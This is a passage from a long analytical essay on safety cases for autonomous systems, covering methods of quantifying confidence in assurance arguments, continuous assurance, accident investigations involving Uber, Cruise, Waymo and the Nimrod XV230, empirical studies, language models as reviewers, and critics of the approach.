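The two results happen to be the same. The second argument now removes less than half of the original doubt, instead of nine tenths. A third argument from the same records would reduce the doubt only to about 5.0%, while halving the chance of an error in the records would reduce it to about 2.8%. Checking the altimeters would therefore make more sense than adding another argument.

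In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) multiply doubts in this way for evidence from different sources. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automatic code analysis gives 90%. The combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by the confidence that the two methods are sufficiently different. If that is 90%, the result is 89.5%, lower than the confidence from testing alone. The result is this low because neither method contributes any confidence if they are not different enough. Keeping the 95% from testing in that case would be more reasonable and would give about 99% overall.

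Most evidence in a safety case cannot serve as a backup for other evidence. For example, simulation shows that a collision rate is acceptable, provided that the simulated encounters are realistic, and recordings from service show that they are. The conclusion needs both, so if the doubt about each is 10% and the doubts are independent, confidence in the conclusion is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The recordings are still valuable, because without them the doubt about the simulator would be larger.

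Confidence in a conclusion can be low when it depends on a long chain of necessary claims. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), in which a company claims that it will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The company has to detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day, revise its safety case within five days, and take the system offline within another day. The confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to 22%. Even with 99% confidence in each of 20 necessary claims, the confidence that all of them are true is only 82% if they are independent.

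The same numbers can therefore lead to very different conclusions. Bloomfield and Rushby show this for three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the three claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nothing is known about how they are related | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | 61% |
| Each covers a separate third of the possible problems | 85% |
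| Each covers the same problems, and the weaker ones add nothing | 90% |
| Each covers all the problems, and their weaknesses are independent | 99.7% |

Reviewers need to know which row applies before they can use any of these figures. They may not be able to tell from a diagram of the argument, because it can show three boxes below a claim whichever row applies.

### When good results lower confidence

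Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, examine whether two arguments give more confidence than one. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts with probabilities that describe how each fact depends on others. In models that include doubt about the evidence, further favourable evidence can lower the probability that a claim is true.

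This can happen when test results are too good. Suppose a system is acceptable if it fails at most once in 1,000 runs. Engineers think there is a 90% chance that it fails once in 2,000 runs, which is acceptable, and a 10% chance that it fails once in 200, which is not. There is also a 5% chance that the oracle is broken and passes every run.

After 1,000 runs without a recorded failure, the engineers can be 99% confident that the system is acceptable, because one that failed once in 200 runs would almost certainly have failed by then. Their confidence should fall to 96% after 5,000 such runs and to 91% after 10,000, because even an acceptable system should have failed about five times in 10,000 runs. By then, a broken oracle is the most likely explanation for the lack of recorded failures, and if the oracle is broken, the tests provide no evidence about the system.

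The calculation depends on the engineers' belief that the system is not perfect. If they thought it might never fail, 10,000 clean runs would be less suspicious. They can also test the oracle with little effort by giving it a known collision and checking whether it reports one. This would be a better use of their time than another 10,000 runs, even though it would add far less to the count of successful tests.

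### Can anyone trust the numbers?

All these calculations start from figures that somebody has to supply, such as "1% doubt about the monitor". In a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, six used theories that represent uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway followed the report with a journal paper in 2017.

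For each method, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce its inventors' own example and then changed the example to see whether the result remained plausible. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. They could not test the other three this way, because two had no worked example to reproduce and the third had an unsuitable one.

Some methods of combining confidence in separate claims, such as averaging, can hide a serious gap. If an argument has 19 claims with 95% confidence and one with 5%, the average is still 90.5%. If the 5% claim is that the brakes work, high confidence in the other claims does not make up for that gap.

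Other results depend on how the developers divide the argument. Two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If the developers split the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each with 95% confidence, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence.

In a third example, the conclusion that a system is safe depended on having a complete list of hazards. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list from 85% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

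Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these problems because reviewers calculate nothing until they have checked the logic and answered every known objection. They would reject an argument that contained a claim with 5% confidence. In the hazard example, their method multiplies by the confidence in the list, so the result is 76.5% when that confidence is 85% and 0.009% when it is 0.01%. They consider the splitting example artificial because each of ten small sets of tests should give less confidence than one large set.

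The reply to the hazard example is convincing, since that error came from a poor formula. The other two replies depend on the reviewers. A claim with 5% confidence is easy to reject, but one with 70% might pass as true, and averaging it with 19 stronger claims would still hide it. The averaging formula itself also doesn't make anyone lower their confidence when they split a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying confidences or adding up doubts in every argument. They now recommend this only in special cases because it gives very low results for large arguments and largely ignores the arguments' structure.

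There is also little evidence that calculated confidence is accurate. Graydon and Holloway found one experiment and one survey. In the experiment, 31 master's students judged short arguments on a five-point scale. The results of one calculation method differed from their judgements by about one point, roughly as much as the students' own judgements varied when they judged the same argument again. But the researchers had used the students' answers both to set up the method and to test it. In the survey, 21 safety experts saw a presentation about another method but no data on its accuracy. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral.

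Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should use such methods to help decide whether to put a critical system into service until there is better evidence that the methods work. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers to compare arguments and decide where more work is worthwhile, but do not claim that the numbers alone can justify such a decision. The uses they recommend are easier to defend. In the altimeter example, improving the records helps more than adding a third argument across a wide range of assumed probabilities, so that conclusion doesn't depend on trusting the final 5.3%.

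### Keeping the argument up to date

Developers also have to repeat this work when the system changes. A new version may invalidate a proof, and the safety case will be wrong until someone notices. Yan and colleagues try to prevent this by connecting their verification tools for robots directly to the safety case. Engineers start with a partly finished case that contains claims such as "the software meets this requirement". After the tools check a requirement, another program automatically places the result under the claim it supports. It does this again when the tools recheck a changed software model.

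One example is a robot that removes screws and adapts its behaviour when it finds a new type. Yan and colleagues suggest that such a robot could check the safety case before adopting a change and refuse it if the evidence no longer supports the claim. If the requirements change, people still have to rewrite them.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar link for a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear storage facility. The robot slows down if radiation exceeds one threshold and stops to await retrieval if it exceeds a higher one. The researchers check the logic of this behaviour with one tool and use PRISM to calculate the probabilities of different outcomes. When a PRISM property or result changes, their software redraws the corresponding part of the argument in Goal Structuring Notation.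 Engineers still have to link the other tool's results by hand.

Abeywickrama and colleagues also propose connecting the argument to the robot's monitors. If a monitor detected that an assumption about a sensor was false, it would reopen the claim that depends on it. One proposed monitor would reopen a claim when confidence in it fell below a threshold such as 95%, which would require the kind of reliable confidence figure that Graydon and Holloway could not find. After a software update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then use cost and importance to decide what to verify first. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that engineers use before deployment, so how well the rest would work is unknown.

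Monitoring can also reduce how many proofs engineers have to repeat. Ishii's proof covers any controller that stays within the model's limits. After an update to Autoware, engineers could therefore repeat only the check that the software respects those limits, and would need a new proof only if it did not.

These links make it less likely that a safety case will cite a proof about an outdated version of the software. They work mainly for the lowest-level claims in the argument, which correspond to things a tool can check. For example, if a delivery robot moves from an office to a hospital, all its proofs may still hold, and the tools would detect no change. Someone would have to realise that patients walk more slowly than office workers and that the old requirements may no longer be safe.

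## Accidents and what the evidence had missed

Assumptions that nobody thought to check are often found only when investigators reconstruct an accident. Reports on three driverless-car companies and one crewed military aircraft are detailed enough for readers to compare the evidence that existed beforehand with what happened.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with one employee behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

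The sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software then kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
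| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

To predict an object's path, the software combined its earlier positions with a typical goal for its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian over a series of positions, and it never classified her as one. She walked across the whole neighbouring lane while the software predicted that she would stay still or travel along the lane.

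The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. By design, it then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might make the car brake hard unnecessarily, and it expected the supervisor to take over in a real emergency. But the car gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could not prevent it by then, so the car sounded an alert and started to slow down gently, 0.2 seconds before impact. It hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

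Judging from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Braking immediately at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 18 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed the car to brake hard even when that would only make a collision less severe, and let braking build up four times as fast.

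The supervisor was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The agency estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time.

Uber had removed two other safeguards. Each car carried a second employee until the autumn of 2017, when Uber decided that one person could do both jobs because a tablet had made it easier to record events. Uber's software also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the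 impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Before the crash, Uber's evidence came largely from driving experience. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles if every run covered the full 11.2-mile loop. Even with no deaths, that distance would rule out only fatality rates above about 540 per 100 million miles, nearly 500 times the US average. Uber had also recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode across its test sites over 18 months. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car never hit a pedestrian. But operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the record does not distinguish the software's actions in those encounters from the operators' actions.

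The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The company trained its operators to watch for them, but it had no formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager.

A safety case would probably have exposed the problem, but this is an inference, because the NTSB recommended a safety management system and compulsory self-assessment reports, not a safety case. Any list of hazards on city streets would obviously include jaywalkers, and the developers would then have needed evidence that the car could handle them. After the crash, Uber used its simulator to show that revised software would have braked more than four seconds before impact, so the simulator was able to represent the situation.

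Uber's own files also contained a defeater for the claim that a supervisor would take over in an emergency. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 supervisors breaking its ban on phones, even though it rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB adds that people monitor automation less well when it seldom fails, so the supervisors were likely to become less attentive as the software improved.

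### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The car was in the lane next to the taxi's, one car length ahead of it, according to Carrier Management (2024). The taxi hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over with the woman trapped beneath it, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

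Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response, and the resulting report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Exponent also found that the car could not have predicted the accident.

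Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another collision. But like any fallback, it is safe only from certain states, and a car with a person underneath it has to stay where it is. The software chose to pull over based on an estimate of what had just happened, and the collision itself had made that estimate unreliable.

Many tests could not have revealed this failure because they end at the first impact. Adaptive stress testing, for example, normally stops a simulation once the system has failed. Let c be the moment of first contact. The result of such a test depends only on the states up to that moment:

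result = g(s₁, s₂, …, s_c)

Suppose two versions of the software drive identically until a collision, after which one keeps the car still and the other pulls over. Both get the same result in every test, however many the engineers run. Counting collisions would not distinguish them either, since each has had one.

The engineers might also discard this scenario because the first impact was unavoidable. Warner and colleagues separated avoidable from unavoidable collisions, which is a fair way to judge how well a planner avoids collisions, but a car still controls what it does after an unavoidable impact.

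To find the failure, engineers would have to continue each simulation until the car is safely at rest and add a second safety property: after hitting a person, the car must not move until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath. The simulator would also have to represent a person lying under the car and what the sensors detect there, which a simulator built only for ordinary traffic may be unable to do.

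Any tests Cruise ran of the car's behavior after a collision had not led it to prevent this outcome. A sound safety case might have exposed the problem, but this inference is weaker than for Uber. A reviewer who asked when pulling over would be dangerous could easily have thought of someone trapped under the car. There was also a precedent, which the NTSB had published in 2019. In Tempe, the impact pushed the pedestrian under the Volvo, which carried her along, and she came to rest 75 feet away. But the reviewer would also have had to doubt that the car could tell a side impact from a person beneath it, and good results in ordinary collisions might have seemed to show that it could.

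Cruise's early communications with some regulators were also incomplete. According to Fortune, the company told them that the car had stopped after hitting the woman but not that it had then dragged her. Cruise says that its staff played, or tried to play, a video showing the dragging, and that the review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel did not establish any intention to deceive. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and examined over 200,000 documents. But the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that its clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report contains almost nothing about how Cruise dealt with GM.

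### Waymo and school buses, 2025–2026

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights to load or unload children. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta broadcast a video of a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month, as Michigan Public (2025) reports. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded more cases.

On 5 November, Waymo assured the Austin school district that software updates were in place to fix the problem. In a letter quoted by School Bus Fleet, the district counted five more violations after that date. Waymo had found a software fault that could make its cars slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers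 in these situations.

Three days later, the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads at the beginning and end of the school day. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that the district had counted 20 violations by early December. On 10 December, Waymo notified NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Violations continued, and Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 by late January.

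*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB's preliminary report, describes one of the later violations, which happened differently. On 12 January, an empty Waymo approached a stopped bus in Austin and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

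Simulating the updated software with a stopped bus would not have revealed this problem, because the car did stop. The failure required a wrong answer from a person, so a valid test has to include the remote assistants and the images they receive. Suppose cars ask for help at one stopped bus in ten and assistants wrongly answer "No" one time in a hundred. The cars would then illegally pass one stopped bus in a thousand, even if the driving software made no mistakes.

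Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) quotes the company's chief safety officer as saying that no incident involved a collision and that Waymo's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. The second claim may be true; five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally on 12 January. But a fair comparison requires each group's rate of violations per stopped bus encountered, and the district's count gives the number of Waymo's violations but not the number of stopped buses its cars encountered.

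Operating experience was a good way to check the repair because violations were much more common than serious crashes. Before the recall, the district recorded an average of more than one violation a week. If Waymo had kept driving as much as before, three weeks of school without a violation would have shown with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. A few violations occurred after the recall, so it did not eliminate the problem, but they do not establish whether the rate fell.

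Waymo already bases its releases on a safety case, but outsiders cannot inspect the case for a particular release to see whether it covered school buses adequately. A sound case would probably have exposed the original fault, since school buses are an ordinary part of city traffic and engineers can test a car with a real bus on a closed track. It would have exposed the wrong answer only if it treated the remote assistants as part of the system. These are inferences, because the NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary findings on 3 March 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

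### Nimrod XV230, 2006

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a crew and made no decisions by itself, but it had a safety case. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

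The executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reproduces in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the accident to three design changes. Engineers fitted a hot-air duct close to a fuel tank in about 1969, added another section of duct in about 1979, and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought that a tank most likely overflowed during refuelling and the fuel ignited on the hot duct. He considered a leaking fuel coupling the next most likely source of the fuel.

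New regulations in 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005 and went wrong in stages:

1. BAE Systems listed the fire hazard from the duct as Hazard H73 but never properly assessed it. The company left 40% of all hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was among them.
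2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the work and did not disclose how many hazards remained open.
3. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge. It did not read the reports carefully and signed off the work.
4. QinetiQ signed it off too, without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
5. The ministry's team then rated the remaining hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

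Three organisations had nominally examined the hazard, but their checks were not independent because the two reviewers relied on work they had not properly read. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and people who held this assumption treated the safety case as paperwork.

Thirty years of flying is weak evidence about the risk of a rare fire. By the 3/p rule, 30 years without a fire in the whole fleet would rule out only rates above about one fire every ten years. When work on the safety case began, the refuelling equipment had also been permanent for less than half of that time, so flights from before it became permanent provided little evidence about the most likely cause of the accident.

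There was also contrary evidence. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". In a chapter of the review that the RAF veterans' association UKMAMS OBA reproduces, he criticises the failure to monitor trends in fuel leaks or analyse past duct failures. Records of these leaks and failures could have served as safety performance indicators for the claim that fuel would not come into contact with hot ducts.

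In his investigation of the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave concluded that if the organisations had prepared the safety case with proper skill and care, they would have identified and dealt with the fire risks, and XV230 would not have been lost. His conclusion is persuasive because the engineers had already listed the hazard, H73, and only had to finish assessing it.

### What accident reports can establish

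One accident is enough to prove that something can fail. The loss of XV230 shows that a compulsory safety case with an independent adviser can fail to deal with a known fatal hazard. The other investigations describe scenarios that other developers can add to their tests, such as a pedestrian whose classification keeps changing, a person under a stopped car, or a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

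These reports cannot show how often safety cases fail or succeed, because investigators mostly study systems that have had an accident or a dangerous incident. Suppose 1% of 900 systems with a safety case have a serious accident, as do 3% of 100 systems without one. Nine of the 12 accidents would then involve a system with a safety case, although those systems were only a third as likely to have an accident. When engineers remove a hazard while writing a safety case, there is usually no accident to investigate.

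Hindsight also makes missed hazards look more obvious than they were. Anyone who knows how the woman in San Francisco was injured will think of a person under the car, but a reviewer in 2022 would have had to pick that possibility out of hundreds. The inferences above about Uber, Cruise and Waymo all have this weakness. A fairer test would be to give reviewers a safety case containing a flaw they haven't been told about, and count how many find it.

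## Surveys, experiments and criticism of safety cases

Controlled studies of safety cases are scarce. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases as weak, even though all three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated. They also think a fair study has to compare safety cases with alternatives such as more testing or a stricter standard, rather than just ask whether safety cases work, because the same money and attention could go into those alternatives.

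Supporters of safety cases claim that several kinds of evidence are better than one, that an explicit argument is better than a collection of reports, and that the developer should write the argument. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the other two.

### Projects that combined several methods

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* compares 11 projects, including the debris-grasping arm and the mine drone. According to its summary, eight teams used simulation, four ran physical or laboratory tests, and four used runtime monitors. No team lists a record of routine service as evidence. The table covers five of the projects.

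| Project | Methods | Problems left open |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle that follows pipes | Argument in Goal Structuring Notation, verification of neural networks, reachability analysis, monitoring, simulation | Uncertain surroundings that the vehicle can observe only in part |
| Robot that hands table legs to a person | Formal verification, simulation, physical experiments | Extending the approach beyond narrow tasks |
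| Fire-fighting drone | Simulation, automatically generated tests, comparison with a model of correct behaviour | Errors in perception, assurance of learned components, permission to operate |
| Robot for nuclear inspections | Model checking, monitoring, simulation | Showing that the evidence is good enough for a nuclear site |
| Domestic robot assistant | Model checking of its decision rules | Different users and changing homes |

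The robot in the table-leg project should let go only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right. The team used the results of each of its methods to improve the models or requirements behind the others.

The comparison has no control group of similar projects that relied on one method. Better evidence for combining methods comes from cases where one method found a fault that another had missed. Bak and Tran's backward analysis and the physical tests of the debris-grasping arm both found faults that simulation had missed. These cases show that a second method can be worth using, but not how a team should divide its budget between methods.

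### What practitioners report

The most ambitious attempt to find out whether safety cases work is a study for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*. They reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners. Habli and colleagues list the seven claims that emerged:

- assurance cases succeed where they are suitable;
- they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone;
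- they allocate responsibility better;
- they organise information better;
- they meet the challenges of certifying modern systems;
- they offer an efficient route to certification;
- they are a practical way to establish that a company took due care.

None of the seven claims is that systems with an assurance case have fewer accidents. The claim about suitability is nearly circular unless someone can say beforehand where an assurance case is suitable. Habli and colleagues point out that the interviewees were reporting on their own work and that the literature contained very little systematic research.

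Other interview studies have the same limitation. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) is based on interviews with nine people. In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (2023), Patient Safety Learning summarises a hospital study of the first documented attempt to write safety cases for clinical pathways. Participants thought the approach had potential value but found it hard to carry out.

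Britain's offshore oil and gas industry has had to produce safety cases since the early 1990s, and the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on that regime in 2003. Wilkinson, in a review of *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, quotes Vectra's finding that the rules had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations in such a structured way. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

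A company that examines its hazards for the first time probably benefits, whatever its staff think of the paperwork. But a rule requiring only a thorough hazard analysis might have had the same effect. The Vectra findings therefore support compulsory hazard analysis more strongly than they support writing a safety argument.

### What a fair comparison would need

Habli and colleagues outline a study that could separate the two. It would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a detailed log of hazards, and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first use interviews and observation to find out whether engineers understood the hazards better. They would then count safety events caused by the software over five years of operation.

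The researchers expect the answer to depend on the system. A more rigorous argument might make little difference for conventional wheel-braking software in a piloted aircraft, but it might reduce accidents for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. Too much formal notation could also do harm by making the argument harder to discuss and hiding doubts that are difficult to formalise.

Testing whether safety cases reduce accidents would take a very large study. Suppose 10% of comparable projects have a serious software-related event within five years, and a safety case halves that figure. Researchers would need about 430 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Companies are unlikely to pay for that, and even less likely to let researchers randomly assign safety cases to projects. Habli and colleagues therefore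 consider detailed observation of real projects more practical than experiments, although they would prefer experiments.

### Two reviewers and three real cases

Researchers can study the quality of arguments without waiting for accidents. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues did so in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They took eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that non-specialists could follow. Two of the researchers independently read each argument and marked any reasoning they considered faulty, then agreed on a joint list.

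| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Joint list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The case for reducing vertical distances included the claim that there was enough evidence that the design of flight-crew training was valid. Only one of the four statements beneath that claim concerned validity. The others were that various parts of the training had a specification. One of the arguments about European airspace covered each region separately and left out what happens when an aircraft passes from one region's controllers to the next. Both reviewers noticed this.

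The two reviewers agreed on little else. In the safety case about vertical distances, the four faults that both found were all of one type, irrelevant evidence. Nearly all the faults of that type came from a single inference that the argument repeated, and Reviewer A marked only the first few repetitions. Reviewer A also found 10 faults of other types and Reviewer B found 3, with none in common.

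The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many faults both reviewers missed. In the airspace case, B found 4 of the 10 faults that A found, which suggests that B finds about 40% of all faults. If B's 8 findings are 40% of the total, there were about 20 faults, and both reviewers missed about 6. This assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. If some are hard for everyone to find, the true number is higher.

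Nobody outside the team checked whether the marked passages were faulty, and the two aviation cases were preliminary versions. The researchers also judged the reasoning, not the systems, and a badly argued conclusion can still be true. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on a single reviewer.

Greenwell and colleagues combined their findings with five existing catalogues of fallacies to make a list of 33 for reviewers to look for. One, oversimplification, is citing results from a model without showing that the model corresponds to the real system. They planned a controlled trial in which students and professional engineers would judge a set of arguments, some with the list and some without. The trial would measure whether the list helps, which the original study could not.

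*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation people use to write an argument influences its structure. The experiment is relevant to authors choosing between diagrams and prose, but it does not measure how well reviewers find flaws.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

Reviewers' time is expensive, so several groups have tried giving some of the work to language models. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) surveyed 14 works on the subject for NASA. Seven proposed using models to write all or part of an argument, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate arguments into a formal language. Only eight of the 14 included a test of whether the idea worked.

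Some of the tests were quizzes about notation, such as how many kinds of element a diagram can contain. The answers are in manuals on the internet, and knowing them is very different from being able to judge an argument. In six of the works, researchers checked whether a model could reproduce something that people had already written. In one test, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Human judges found that it fully matched more than half of the defeaters on the existing list.

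That result is hard to interpret. The examples in these tests came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models may have reproduced answers from that data. The examples were also small and academic, with little of the detail that real certification requires. Graydon and Lehman concluded that there was no evidence that any such ability extends to full safety arguments in any field.

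Language models have improved greatly since that survey, and current ones would probably score higher on the same tests. But they are also more likely to have been trained on the published examples, so a higher score would not be conclusive.

A reviewer needs to know both the share of known defeaters that a model finds and the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. Suppose a safety case has 500 claims, of which 10 are flawed, and a model flags 80% of the flawed claims and 10% of the sound ones. It produces 57 warnings, of which only 8 are correct, and people still have to read all 57 and decide which to take seriously. Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising a model is a different task from reviewing a case directly, and that nobody knows how well people do it.

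Researchers would therefore compare the person and the model working together with realistic alternatives, such as a person using a checklist of common defeaters. The fairest test material would be unpublished safety cases with planted flaws. Researchers could count the flaws found, the false alarms and the hours spent.

Using a model to write the safety case carries another risk. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work by making engineers understand their own system better. If that is the main benefit, having a model write the argument could remove it, even if the finished document is excellent. Engineers would do more of the thinking themselves if the model only criticised their draft.

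### The critics' case

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Her main objection is to starting from that conclusion, because people who set out to defend a conclusion tend to notice the evidence for it and overlook the evidence against it, a tendency called confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises this criticism and a related one, that companies often try to provide assurance after the fact.

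Selecting which test results to report can make them almost useless as evidence. Suppose a safe system passes any given test with probability 95%, and an unsafe one with probability 70%. If engineers choose ten tests in advance and the system passes them all, that result is about 21 times as likely if the system is safe (60% against 2.8%). If they instead run 20 tests and report only ten passes in the safety case, those passes are almost no evidence of safety, because even the unsafe system has a 98% chance of passing at least ten. An engineer could produce such a safety case from genuine results without intending to mislead anyone, by leaving out failed tests that they honestly thought were badly designed.

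Safety cases can also lead to what MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes as a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe. It cites the Nimrod as an example, although Haddon-Cave concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft.

The natural remedy for this bias is to begin with a hazard analysis led by people outside the design team. They would succeed by finding ways the system could cause harm, and they would start while the design could still change.

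In *Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and colleagues start from ordinary engineering practice. According to Habli and colleagues, they favour highly prescriptive standards for each field, with stronger review and inspection like that in civil engineering. In an earlier talk, *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases* (2010), Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues asked why regulators should treat software differently from other engineers' products. They also argued that assessors examine a company's development process because they can, and that evidence about this process should be irrelevant to certifying the product.

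A prescriptive standard makes assessments easier to repeat. Two inspectors who apply the same load test to a bridge should get the same result, and they can compare one bridge with another. If each developer writes its own argument, assessors have to judge a new line of reasoning every time. The small overlap between the findings of Greenwell's two reviewers suggests that such judgments are hard to repeat in practice.

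The best evidence for prescription comes from aviation software, where DO-178C has a very good record. But the standard is slow to adapt, and Rushby notes in *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments* that its last revision took ten years. A prescriptive standard also depends on an argument. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* says that the committee writing a standard constructs a generic safety case for a whole class of systems, usually without recording it. Even if the committee's reasoning is excellent, a developer with an unusual design cannot check whether it still applies without a record of it.

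### Which replies have evidence behind them?

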